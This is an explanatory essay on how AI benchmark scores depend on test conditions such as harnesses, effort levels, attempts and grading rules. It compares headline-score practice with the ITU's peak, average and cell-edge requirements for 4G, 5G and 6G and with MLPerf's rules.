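# Peak and typical performance in AI benchmark claims: should headline scores follow test conditions like those of IMT-Advanced?

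## How a benchmark score is produced

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and AI developers cite the scores to show what a new model can do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. It also scored 99.9% on the same benchmark in a run where different software connected the model to the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

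ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, published both figures, and neither is a mistake. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in its opening lines. A headline score is the benchmark figure that a developer puts first when it announces a model. Arguments about headline scores are mostly about which of several true figures should come first, and they are easier to follow if you know how a tester gets a percentage from a set of tasks.

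### The steps of a run

The test conditions are everything a tester decides before a run: the tasks, the harness, the effort level, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing resources and the scoring rule. No common rulebook sets them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

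Producing a benchmark score starts with a set of tasks. GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, has 198 multiple-choice questions. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has 100 everyday errands, such as choosing a restaurant for a group from a folder of emails and saved listings that contradict each other. The tester then decides whether to run every task. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, because of trouble with its infrastructure. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) calls it "silent subsetting" when a tester reports a partial run as a full one.

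Testers have to choose the model version carefully because one product name often covers several models. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes a 2024 case in which Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus with a table comparing it to GPT-4, using scores that OpenAI had published a year earlier. By then OpenAI was serving a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, which did better than Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. When Epoch AI ran openly available models through various hosting services, some services cut answers short. On one service, the instruction about how hard to reason never arrived correctly, so all three levels of reasoning scored the same.

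A model by itself only turns text into more text. The harness is the software around it that gives it the task, keeps its notes, runs its tools and collects its answer. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on a long task. The harness assembles a prompt from the task description and the events so far, then checks whether the model's output is an answer or a request to use a tool. It carries out tool requests, handles errors, shortens the record when it grows too long, and eventually stops the run. Developers must decide how each of these steps works. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter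 than with the Standard harness.

Even a multiple-choice test needs a prompt that gives the model instructions with each question. Epoch AI compared four public programs that run GPQA-Diamond and found that each worded the prompt differently. The programs also had three different defaults for temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Epoch AI could not tell the effect of these differences from noise on such a simple test. With earlier models, the prompt could raise the score. Chan reports that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, when OpenAI had it reason step by step, and 87.2% with the method OpenAI used for rival models. The announcement showed the 88.7% beside the rivals' scores.

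Most current models also have an effort level, which controls how much computation the model spends on reasoning before it answers. More effort usually raises both the score and the price. The levels have names such as low, medium and high, but these do not correspond across companies. Koc and colleagues planned three settings for every model, but some models could only switch reasoning on or off, so two of their three settings were the same. OpenAI writes under its GPT-6 Astra results, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Two scores in the same column may therefore come from different settings.

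A score also depends on the tools and hardware the tester provides. ARC Prize disables tools such as code execution unless a run's published settings declare them, and it does not allow web search, which could leak its private tasks. On coding tests, the tester also supplies a computer, and the amount of memory it has can determine which models pass. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a statistics task on which some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages. The installation works with plenty of memory but crashes if memory is tight, before the model has written any code of its own. A model that does the mathematics from scratch can still pass with the smaller amount of memory.

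The same model at the same settings can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so the tester must also decide how many attempts to make and what counts as success across them. ARC Prize makes a single run. Koc and colleagues made three attempts at each task for every combination of model, harness and effort setting. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out a program's logic without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Testers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k do.

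A grader decides whether an attempt passes. It may be program code, a second AI model working from a list of criteria, or a person; Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testers often combine them. Testers also choose how strict to be. In the restaurant errand, 828 of 846 attempts picked the right venue, but only 220 passed, because a pass required all nine checks. Another 518 failed only because they did not name the files behind the recommendation. A tester who cared only about the venue would have reported 98% where Koc and colleagues reported 26%. Their standard is fair because the errand included naming the files, though a user who just wanted a restaurant might not choose it.

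A score can also depend on how the grader finds the answer, since a model may write a page of text around it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found that published rules for extracting answers gave scores up to 79.7 percentage points apart on the same text.

The final score is an average, and the tester chooses what goes into it. The overall 62.5% that Koc and colleagues give for GPT-6 Astra pools results from five harnesses and three effort settings. This pooled score is useful for comparing models, but no single user works under that mixture of conditions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to fit the statistic to the purpose, using a mean for the typical case and worst-case statistics for judging risk.

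### Peak, typical, floor and delivered performance

An invented example shows how much such statistics can differ. A tester runs a model ten times on the same ten tasks, at the settings most users get. The model passes four tasks every time. It passes another four in eight, six, four and two runs respectively, and it never passes the remaining two. That makes 60 passes in 100 attempts. The model scores 70% in four runs, 60% in three, 50% in two and 40% in one.

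The tester then tries elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computation or extra training to bring out the most a model can do. The tester sets the highest effort level, uses a harness tuned to this model and allows ten fresh attempts at each task. The model passes nine of the ten tasks at least once.

| What the tester counts | Result | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed in all ten ordinary runs | 40% | pass^10 |
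| Score that nine of the ten ordinary runs reach or exceed | 50% | floor |
| Average of the ten ordinary runs | 60% | typical performance |
| Best single ordinary run | 70% | |
| Tasks passed in at least one ordinary run | 80% | pass@10 |
| Tasks passed at least once after elicitation | 90% | peak score |

The peak score is the best result under any setting, harness or number of attempts. Typical performance is the average result at the settings most users get, with one attempt per task. The floor is the result that all but a small, stated share of users or attempts reach or exceed. In the table, that share is one run in ten. A stricter tester might use one in twenty (the 5th percentile), which would take more than ten runs to estimate.

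The floor also depends on what one counts. Nobody outside a laboratory gives a model the same ten tasks over and over. Suppose instead that ten people each bring one of the tasks and try it many times, with the success rates above. Four people always succeed and two never do. The average success rate is still 60%, but the highest rate that at least nine of the ten people reach is zero, because any nine of them include someone who never succeeds.

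The table has no row for delivered performance, meaning what people get from the system in real work. That depends on users' own tasks, instructions and software, which form a different distribution from the test's. The system would complete nearly all of an office's work if it resembled the four easy tasks, but none if it resembled the two hard ones. The product may also differ from the tested system. OpenAI notes that it tested GPT-6 Astra in its research environment or through its API, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its instructions and tools differ.

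Without the table, a reader cannot tell whether a published 60% is this model's typical performance, the peak score of a weaker model or the lowest score of a stronger one. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* describes the problem in research papers, where a reader may be unable to tell whether a score came from a single attempt or from a thousand attempts with a separate checker selecting the best.

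Knowing that the figure is an average helps only partly, because average accuracy cannot separate a system that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random just as often (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). A model that passed the same six of ten tasks in every run would also average 60%, and its users could learn which tasks not to give it.

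Comparisons are affected most, because the two scores may come from different rows. After the GPT-6 Astra launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later explained that the two figures came from different harnesses, and admitted that TNW had published the comparison too.

### Leaked questions and badly made tasks

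Two other faults distort scores, and better test conditions or a different choice of headline result would fix neither. One is leakage, where a model's training data may have included the questions and their answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. The other is bad tasks. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, for instance because hidden tests required details that the instructions left out. Two testers using identical settings would get much the same misleading score from such a benchmark. Repairing it means writing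 new tasks and keeping them private.

### The comparison with mobile telephony

Mobile networks have a similar gap between the best figure and the ordinary one. A phone close to a mast with no other users can receive data far faster than a phone at the edge of a crowded cell, the area that one mast serves. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, addressed this gap in its 2008 requirements for IMT-Advanced, the fourth generation (4G) of mobile radio technology. Besides a theoretical peak, the requirements set minimums for the average and for the cell edge under defined test conditions. The cell-edge rate is the rate that 95% of users in a cell reach or exceed, so it is a floor in the sense above. Phones on real 4G networks still ran far below the peak. The analogy with AI may not hold fully, because a population of AI tasks has no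 equivalent of a cell edge that engineers can model.

There are three views of what developers should do about AI scores. The first is that they should fix the conditions so that every model faces the same test. ARC Prize, for example, aims to use the same procedure for all test-takers, human or machine. The second is that they should report the best result, because a score should show what a system can do when someone tries hard. OpenAI does this in its table, and so does Epoch AI in an index that combines many benchmarks and takes each model's highest score on each of them. The third is that they should publish the peak score, typical performance and the floor side by side, and let readers use the figure that fits their purpose.

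## What IMT-Advanced required and what 4G networks delivered

The speed of 1 Gbit/s, often mistaken for a requirement of the 4G standard, comes from the ITU's *Framework and overall objectives of the future development of IMT-2000* (2003), a recommendation from the early days of third-generation (3G) networks. The ITU predicted that by around 2010 new radio technology would have to support about 100 Mbit/s for users on the move and about 1 Gbit/s for users who stayed more or less in one place. It described both figures as "targets for research and investigation".

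The ITU published the minimum requirements five years later, in *Requirements related to technical performance for IMT-Advanced radio interface(s)* (2008), or Report M.2134. The introduction repeats the two figures from the 2003 recommendation as research targets, but neither is a requirement. To qualify, a technology had to reach a peak of 15 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth and be able to use up to 40 MHz of spectrum, which together give 600 Mbit/s. At that efficiency, a network would need about 67 MHz to reach 1 Gbit/s. The ITU encouraged developers to support up to 100 MHz, enough for 1.5 Gbit/s, but did not require it. The best-known 4G figure, 1 Gbit/s, therefore predates the requirements, and a technology could meet them with a peak 40% lower.

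### Peak, average and cell edge

The ITU expressed its main speed requirements as spectral efficiencies, meaning data rate divided by bandwidth. An efficiency of 1 bit/s/Hz gives 1 Mbit/s for every megahertz. Operators hold different amounts of spectrum, and a developer cannot improve its result on this measure just by assuming more spectrum.

Peak spectral efficiency is the highest theoretical rate, per hertz of bandwidth, that a single phone could receive if it had all of a cell's radio resources to itself and every bit arrived without error. The calculation leaves out the parts of the signal that carry no user data, such as the reference signals that phones tune to and the guard times between transmissions. IMT-Advanced required at least 15 bit/s/Hz on the downlink (mast to phone) and 6.75 bit/s/Hz on the uplink (phone to mast).

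The average requirement concerns the whole cell. Testers count the bits that all users correctly receive over a period, then divide by the length of the period, the bandwidth and the number of cells:

η = (χ₁ + χ₂ + … + χₙ) / (T × ω × M)

Here χ₁ to χₙ are the numbers of bits that each of the n users receives, T is the time, ω is the channel bandwidth and M is the number of cells. The result, η, is the cell spectral efficiency, which measures what an average cell carries for all of its users together. Neighbouring cells interfere with each other less if they use different slices of spectrum, so a developer could raise the rate in every cell by giving the network three slices instead of one. The ITU counts all three slices in ω, which lowers the score again.

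For the cell edge, testers work out a separate figure for each user i:

γᵢ = χᵢ / (Tᵢ × ω)

Tᵢ is the time that user's session was active. Testers then rank the users and take the value at the 5% point of the distribution. The measure depends only on this ranking, not on location as its name suggests, so a user close to the mast can also land in the bottom 5% if a building blocks the signal.

The ITU set these minimums for four test environments. "Microcellular" means small cells in a dense city centre, with antennas below the rooftops. "Base coverage urban" means larger city cells with antennas above the rooftops, and "high speed" means large cells that serve fast cars and trains. The table gives the downlink values in bit/s/Hz.

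| Test environment | Peak | Average per cell | Cell edge | Peak divided by cell edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 15 | 3 | 0.1 | 150 |
| Microcellular | 15 | 2.6 | 0.075 | 200 |
| Base coverage urban | 15 | 2.2 | 0.06 | 250 |
| High speed | 15 | 1.1 | 0.04 | 375 |

The peak is the same in every row because its calculation assumes no errors and no other users, so the surroundings don't affect it. Someone who knew only the peak would not know that the minimum for train passengers was less than half the minimum for office workers.

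The ITU also set requirements for qualities other than speed, using different statistics. A voice caller suffered an outage if fewer than 98% of the call's data packets arrived within 50 milliseconds, and fewer than 2% of callers could suffer one. Within those limits, a base coverage urban cell had to carry 40 active callers per megahertz. For moving users, the ITU required a phone to be able to send at a set rate with median signal quality, such as 0.55 bit/s/Hz at 120 km/h in the base coverage urban environment. The limit on delay described a best case, requiring a one-way delay under 10 milliseconds on a network with a single user, for a packet that could be empty apart from its header.

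All of these were "minimum requirements", whether they were based on a best case, an average, a median or a floor. "Minimum" meant that a candidate had to reach the number, not that users would.

### An urban cell with 40 MHz

Spectral efficiencies are easier to picture as speeds. We can convert the table's row for the base coverage urban environment by assuming that the operator has 40 MHz for the downlink and ten people are using the cell.

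| What the figure describes | Calculation | Downlink rate |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, one user alone in perfect conditions | 15 × 40 | 600 Mbit/s |
| Whole cell, shared by everyone in it | 2.2 × 40 | 88 Mbit/s |
| Average user, with ten in the cell | 88 ÷ 10 | 8.8 Mbit/s |
| Cell-edge rate | 0.06 × 40 | 2.4 Mbit/s |

The peak rate is 250 times the cell-edge rate. Imperfect radio conditions account for a factor of 6.8, the drop from 600 to 88 Mbit/s, and the difference between the average user and one at the cell edge accounts for a factor of 3.7. The largest factor, 10, comes from sharing each cell among ten users, a number the ITU chose. With five users, the average user would have 17.6 Mbit/s, and the cell-edge rate would probably rise by a similar proportion. An AI tester similarly influences the gap between pass@k and pass^k by choosing the number of attempts.

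On the uplink, the same cell has a peak of 270 Mbit/s, a shared total of 56 Mbit/s and a cell-edge rate of 1.2 Mbit/s.

The ITU calculated only the peak rates at 40 MHz, as examples in a footnote. The other rows are illustrative and extrapolate beyond the official test conditions. The official urban simulation used 10 MHz in each direction, or 20 MHz if the two directions took turns on the same frequencies. At 10 MHz, the four downlink figures become 150, 22, 2.2 and 0.6 Mbit/s. Scaling them to 40 MHz assumes that efficiency stays constant, which requires the mast to transmit more power as the band widens. The ITU's urban test conditions double the power from about 40 watts at 10 MHz to about 80 watts at 20 MHz, but they give no value for 40 MHz.

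The antennas differ as well. The ITU assumed four receiving antennas on the phone when it set the downlink peak, but two when it set the average and cell-edge figures. A phone can separate at most as many parallel streams of data as it has antennas, so the two-antenna phone behind the 2.4 Mbit/s would have a peak nearer 300 than 600 Mbit/s, and a ratio of peak to floor of about 125. The ITU did not make these antenna numbers part of the requirement, but it kept the same difference in its test conditions. The two ends of the 250-to-1 ratio therefore describe different equipment, much as a peak score from one harness and a typical score from another describe different systems.

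### How a technology passed

The ITU's *Guidelines for evaluation of radio interface technologies for IMT-Advanced* (Report M.2135-1, 2009) sets out the test conditions. Evaluators could check some requirements by inspection, which meant reading the proposal, and others by calculation. The rest needed computer simulation.

Evaluators calculated the peak from its definition, the antenna numbers and the developer's description of the technology. The ITU told outside evaluators to follow the developer's own calculation if the developer had properly justified it.

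The average and cell-edge rates came from a simulation of a whole network. The urban case had 19 sites on a hexagonal grid, each with three cells, and ten users per cell, for a total of 57 cells and 570 users. The map wrapped around at its edges so that every cell had neighbours to interfere with it. The program placed users at random and computed the signal and interference between each phone and each cell. Every user always had more data waiting. The simulation also included transmission errors, repeated packets and late or mistaken reports of signal quality. Evaluators reran it with users in new places until the results settled. Developers were also supposed to state confidence intervals.

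| Test environment | Distance between sites | Antenna height | User speed | Where the users are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 60 m | 6 m | 3 km/h | On one floor of a building |
| Microcellular | 200 m | 10 m | 3 km/h | Half indoors, half on foot outside |
| Base coverage urban | 500 m | 25 m | 30 km/h | All in vehicles |
| High speed | 1,732 m | 35 m | 120 km/h | All in fast vehicles |

The meaning of "95% of users" depends on these details. Everyone in the base coverage urban test is in a vehicle on the street, which weakens their signal by about 9 decibels, or seven-eighths of its power. The ITU also described a suburban variant in which half the users are indoors and lose 20 decibels, which leaves 1% of the power, but it made that variant optional. A technology could therefore meet every urban requirement even if a person in a back bedroom, served by a rooftop mast down the road,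 got less than the cell-edge rate.

The ITU held the test surroundings constant but let developers tune their own technology to them. Developers supplied their own scheduler, the software that decides which phone the mast serves from moment to moment. They also chose how phones pick a cell, how far the antennas tilt, and how many antennas to use, up to eight on the mast and two on the phone.

A scheduler that favours phones with strong signals raises the average but leaves less capacity for the weakest users, while one that favours the weakest users lowers the average. A developer running two separate simulations could have tuned one for each requirement, so the ITU required both figures to come from the same simulation and both to pass. This is probably the most useful rule in the document for anyone who wants AI developers to publish a floor beside an average, because it ensures that both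 figures describe the same system at the same settings. Developers could calculate the peak separately.

Developers did much of the testing themselves. The ITU's *Requirements, evaluation criteria and submission templates for the development of IMT-Advanced* (2008) required each complete submission to include an initial evaluation against all the criteria, which the developer could either carry out itself or endorse from somebody else. Outside evaluation groups could then check all or part of a proposal. They could use their own simulation software, which gave some protection against errors in the developer's program but could also produce different results for the same technology. The ITU encouraged the groups to share methods and data where possible.

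The ITU made the final decision. A technology needed to meet the requirements in only three of the four test environments, so one that failed the high-speed test, for instance, could still become part of IMT-Advanced.

The IMT-Advanced evaluation did not require anyone to build a network or test phones around a city. Doing so would have been difficult in 2008, because the evaluation was meant to choose among technologies that operators had not yet deployed. The ITU also accepted that thorough testing in every environment would cost too much, and it chose its parameters partly to reduce the evaluators' work. In the voice test, it limited the bandwidth to 5 MHz in each direction because simulating more users would have taken too long.

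The ITU wrote that the requirements were not meant to describe "how the IMT-Advanced technologies might perform in actual deployments". They applied to the technology and set no minimum speed for any network, phone or customer. Operators also did not have to follow the test's mast spacing, power levels or other parameters. An operator could place its masts much further apart than 500 metres, use a quarter of the 40 MHz and still run a technology that had passed.

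### What phones received

Opensignal, which measures mobile networks through software on people's phones, put the worldwide average 4G download speed at 16.6 Mbit/s in 2017, when 4G was the newest technology most people could buy. That is about one thirty-sixth of the 600 Mbit/s peak and one sixtieth of the 1 Gbit/s research target. The figure is too old to show what speed a phone gets in 2026.

The 2017 average looks better, however, against the other rows of the urban example. It is nearly twice the 8.8 Mbit/s that each of ten users would get with 40 MHz, and more than seven times the 2.2 Mbit/s they would get with 10 MHz. This is probably because real cells are seldom as busy as the simulated ones. Most phones in a cell are idle at any moment, so a person who runs a speed test can often use a large part of the cell's capacity. The ITU had said that its test environments represented "the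 more stringent radio operating environments". Its average was for a crowded cell, so it is lower than typical performance if most people use their phones in quieter ones.

4G phones ran far below the peak, but neither that gap nor the worldwide mean of 16.6 Mbit/s shows whether the technology met its requirements. The mean combines results from different countries and operators, and it can't be used to work out what speeds the slowest 5% of users received. Checking whether 4G met the minimum requirement would take the full distribution of speeds, measured in places and at times that resemble the ITU's conditions.

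Several factors keep the speed on a phone below the peak, and the ITU's figures show roughly how large some of their effects are.

A network's speed depends on how much spectrum its operator has. An IMT-Advanced technology had to be able to use 40 MHz, but an operator with a licence for only 10 MHz could offer at most a quarter of the 600 Mbit/s, even to a single user in perfect conditions. The average and cell-edge rates shrink in the same proportion, so two networks with the same equipment can have very different speeds.

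Sharing a cell can reduce a user's speed more than a shortage of spectrum does. In the urban example, it cuts the speed one person could get by nine-tenths. Unlike the amount of licensed spectrum, the number of users changes through the day, so the same phone in the same place may be fast at dawn and slow in the evening.

The signal weakens with distance and with every wall it passes through. When it is weak, or when neighbouring cells interfere, the mast has to send data in a slower form that survives errors better and resend what the phone did not receive. The peak calculation assumes that no errors occur, so it excludes all of this.

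The handset also limits speed. A phone with two receiving antennas cannot reach a peak rate that requires four. Nor can a phone use a band that its radio does not support, however much spectrum the operator has there. A customer with an old phone may therefore see no benefit when the network improves.

A cell's speed also depends on backhaul, the cable or microwave link that connects the mast to the rest of the operator's network. If that link carries 50 Mbit/s, everyone in the cell together gets at most 50 Mbit/s. The ITU restricted its evaluation to the radio link. Even for the time a phone takes to switch between cells, the ITU told evaluators to assume that the rest of the network responds instantly. Benchmarks of AI models similarly leave out the slow databases, missing permissions and awkward file formats that a model encounters in an office.

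Much early 4G did not use IMT-Advanced technology. A table in a document on the website of IEEE 802, the committee behind the Wi-Fi standards, lists the first generation of LTE and Mobile WiMAX under IMT-2000, the ITU's name for 3G. Operators sold both as 4G, although that use of the name was disputed. Opensignal's average therefore probably includes many networks whose technology was never tested against the IMT-Advanced requirements. Part of the apparent shortfall against the 600 Mbit/s peak comes from comparing those networks with a standard they did not use.

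### The 5G and 6G requirements

The ITU kept the pairing of peak and 5th percentile for 5G, which it calls IMT-2020, and made the 5th-percentile figure more prominent. *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2020 radio interface(s)* (ITU, 2017) sets a peak data rate of 20 Gbit/s and, for dense urban areas, a "user experienced data rate" of 100 Mbit/s, defined as the 5th percentile of user speeds. Readers no longer have to multiply an efficiency by a bandwidth to get the lower rate, and they can easily see that the peak is 200 times higher.

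The ITU, however, calls the 20 Gbit/s a minimum requirement and the 100 Mbit/s a target value. The lower figure is called the user experienced data rate, although no user has to experience it. The contents list of the ITU (2017) evaluation guidelines for 5G places it under calculation, and evaluators can obtain it by multiplying the simulated 5th-percentile efficiency by the bandwidth.

The table compares the 5G downlink efficiencies with those of the nearest 4G test environments to show where the ITU asked for the most improvement.

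| Requirement (bit/s/Hz) | 4G | 5G | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 15 | 30 | 2 times |
| Average, indoor | 3 | 9 | 3 times |
| Average, dense city | 2.6 | 7.8 | 3 times |
| Average, rural or high speed | 1.1 | 3.3 | 3 times |
| 5th percentile, indoor | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 times |
| 5th percentile, dense city | 0.075 | 0.225 | 3 times |
| 5th percentile, rural or high speed | 0.04 | 0.12 | 3 times |

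Average and 5th-percentile spectral efficiency rose by more than peak spectral efficiency did. The peak data rate rose from 600 Mbit/s to 20 Gbit/s, a factor of 33, but most of that increase comes from bandwidth. Reaching 20 Gbit/s at 30 bit/s/Hz takes about 667 MHz, and reaching 100 Mbit/s at the dense urban 5th percentile takes about 444 MHz. The general bandwidth requirement was only 100 MHz, although a 5G technology also had to support up to 1 GHz in the higher frequency bands. An operator with 100 MHz would have a peak rate of 3 Gbit/s and a 5th-percentile rate of 22.5 Mbit/s.

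The 5G list also includes a reliability requirement that a small packet sent at the edge of coverage arrive within one millisecond, with a failure rate of no more than one in 100,000. It is unclear how firmly the ITU applied this requirement. A comment under IEEE ComSoc's *IMT-2030 (“6G”) Minimum Technology Performance Requirements for Radio Interface Technologies* (2026), an article on an engineering society's blog, says that none of the three 5G technologies the ITU accepted met the requirements for very low delay and very high reliability. According to another comment, 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes most mobile specifications, froze its package in June 2020 to meet the ITU's deadline but did not finish the relevant part until December 2022. Both comments are unsigned, so they are weak evidence. If they are right, the ITU accepted a technology based on features whose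 specification was unfinished, which is a risk whenever evaluators work from a developer's description.

The ITU has kept the pairing again for 6G, or IMT-2030. Its working party agreed on the draft requirements in February 2026 and expected formal approval in December, according to the ITU's *IMT-2030* announcement. Lee's *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization* says that the draft keeps all the 5G measures and adds six. Lee chairs the ITU group that coordinates the process and works for Samsung, which has a commercial interest in 6G. Lee lists the old pair as "theoretical peak data rate" and "5th percentile user data rate". In December 2024, the working text in 3GPP's *Moderator's summary for discussion on IMT-2030 TPRs* still used "peak data rate" and "user experienced data rate". The definitions had hardly changed since 5G, but the newer names make it clearer that nobody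 should expect the first figure and that one user in twenty may get less than the second.

One of the added measures is a set of composite requirements. It may have grown out of the 2024 discussion, in which Huawei, Ericsson, Samsung and others proposed a joint requirement, for example on data rate, delay and reliability together. A joint requirement would extend the 4G rule about using a single simulation for the average and the cell edge, so a technology could not pass by being fast in one configuration and reliable in another.

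*Operator-Controlled 6G* (2026) lists peak rates of 36 Gbit/s on the downlink and 18 Gbit/s on the uplink among the ITU's minimum requirements for 6G. *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (2026) reports that in June 2026 3GPP approved the same rates for its own 6G study, over 600 MHz of spectrum. The downlink rate works out at 60 bit/s/Hz, twice the 5G peak. 3GPP's downlink efficiency target for dense urban areas is 23.4 bit/s/Hz, exactly three times the 5G average for such areas. If that target is also an average, the peak doubles and the average triples, as they did from 4G to 5G.

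Describing 6G as a 200 Gbit/s standard repeats the mistake made with 4G and 1 Gbit/s. The ITU's 2023 framework gave 50, 100 and 200 Gbit/s as possible peak rates, and ISPreview's *ITU sets framework for future 6G mobile broadband standard* (2023) explained that these were estimated targets for research. The minimum peak rate that the ITU later drafted is lower than all three. As with 4G, the larger numbers came out years before the requirements.

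The draft requirements also keep the disclaimer that they do not guarantee performance in real networks, as IEEE ComSoc notes. Developers can submit technologies from February 2027, and these will again undergo simulations, calculations and inspections, this time in seven test environments.

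## The case for fixed, common test conditions

Supporters of fixed conditions argue that scores can rank models only if every model took the same test. ARC Prize aims for a procedure in which "no one is benefited by having additional information, context, strategy, or answers". It wants to avoid false alarms about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. A high score would be a false alarm if it came from help someone gave the model.

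On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two earlier sets of visual puzzles, a model receives a puzzle and returns an answer grid, without an agent harness or tools. The games of ARC-AGI-3 need software to carry the moves back and forth, and ARC Prize built its Standard harness to be minimal and the same for every company's models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, excludes harnesses designed for a particular kind of task from the official leaderboard. Their results go on a community leaderboard, whose scores ARC Prize does not normally verify.

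The Decoder, a technology news site, explains that the test should measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a system around it. In a trial with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game environment with a hand-made harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A headline score from the familiar environment would have been a poor measure of how the model handles new tasks.

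Even when a harness brings a real improvement, the score may not show the added cost. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31, about 38 times as much. A reader who saw the 54% beside another model's score without a harness could easily conclude that Gemini 3 Pro was the better model.

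ARC Prize publishes its testing code and the settings for each model, so outsiders can see which conditions it fixed. But it doesn't keep to all of its conditions. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but it lists a cost of $26,098 for GPT-6 Astra's best run with the Standard harness. Neither the policy nor the announcement explains the difference.

### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

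MLPerf is a family of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, MLPerf's closed division exists to compare systems "apples-to-apples", and everyone in it must use the same model. In the open division, companies may retrain the model or use a different one.

*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), which covers running trained models, describes the closed division's rules. Companies use the same data and must reach nearly the same accuracy as a reference version. For one image classifier with a reference accuracy of 76.46%, the minimum is 75.70%. Without such a minimum, a company could make its system faster by letting it make more mistakes. Companies that submit open entries must document how they depart from the closed rules, and these entries are generally not directly comparable, even with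 each other.

MLPerf also limits what a company can gain from a lucky run. In the test that imitates a busy website, a company runs its system five times and the slowest result counts. For training time, *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) requires five or ten runs, depending on the task, and the score is the average after the fastest and slowest are dropped. An AI developer that reports its best result at any effort level does nearly the opposite.

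The comparison with AI scores is limited, though, because MLPerf holds the model fixed and compares the machines that run it, whereas a capability benchmark compares the models. It's fairly easy to give two chips the same model, but harder to give two models the same harness fairly, because one of them may have learned to work with different software.

### What ITU-style conditions would mean for AI

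The ITU wrote its rules for radio, so the last column below is an adaptation and not something the ITU has proposed.

| Element | ITU rule for IMT-Advanced | Equivalent for an AI benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Test environments | Four, each with its own minimums | Named kinds of work, such as fixing bugs or running office errands, each with its own score |
| Harness | Developers bring their own scheduler and describe it | A common harness, or the developer's own with its code published |
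| Effort level | Developers declare the number of antennas, within a limit | One declared level for the whole run, within a spending limit |
| Attempts | Evaluators place users at random again until results settle | A number fixed in advance, with every attempt counted |
| Joint run | Average and cell edge come from the same simulation | Accuracy, floor, cost and speed come from the same attempts |
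| Uncertainty | Developers should state confidence intervals | An interval beside every score |
| Self-report | Developers evaluate against every criterion | A score for every environment, including the bad ones |
| Outside checking | Independent groups repeat all or part of the evaluation | Outside testers rerun at least a sample |

Like the ITU's evaluation, an AI benchmark could cover only a few environments, and the choice matters because results from one may not carry over to another. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* describes an "offline" test, in which all the data is available at once, and a "server" test, in which requests arrive at random and the system must answer nearly all of them within a time limit. Every system was slower in the server test, some by about 3% and others by about half, so a buyer with a busy website could pick the wrong machine from the offline results alone. MLPerf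 publishes no overall score, on the grounds that any weighting of the tasks would be subjective.

Requiring accuracy and price to come from the same run would stop a developer from quoting accuracy at the highest effort level and price at the lowest. ARC Prize already prints each score beside the cost of the same run. The ITU told evaluators to use the same system simulation for average performance, cell-edge performance and the test of fast-moving users.

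Current practice is furthest from the ITU's rules on confidence intervals. ARC Prize makes a single run, so its leaderboard cannot show how much a score would change if the model played again. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a 95% interval around one run is about 8 points either way. Averaging five runs would narrow that to about 3.5 points, but it would cost five times as much, a serious objection when one run costs $26,000.

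A floor needs far more data than an average does. MLPerf's authors wanted to be 99% confident that a system answers 99% of requests in time, and they worked out the number of requests from this formula:

N = z² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here p is the share that must arrive in time, m is the acceptable error in that share, and z is 2.576 for 99% confidence. With p at 0.99 and m at 0.0005, N is 262,742. A chip can answer that many requests in an afternoon, but running an AI agent on that many office tasks would be impractical. An AI tester would need about 790 independent attempts to check a 95% success rate to within 2 percentage points. That many attempts is feasible for short tasks.

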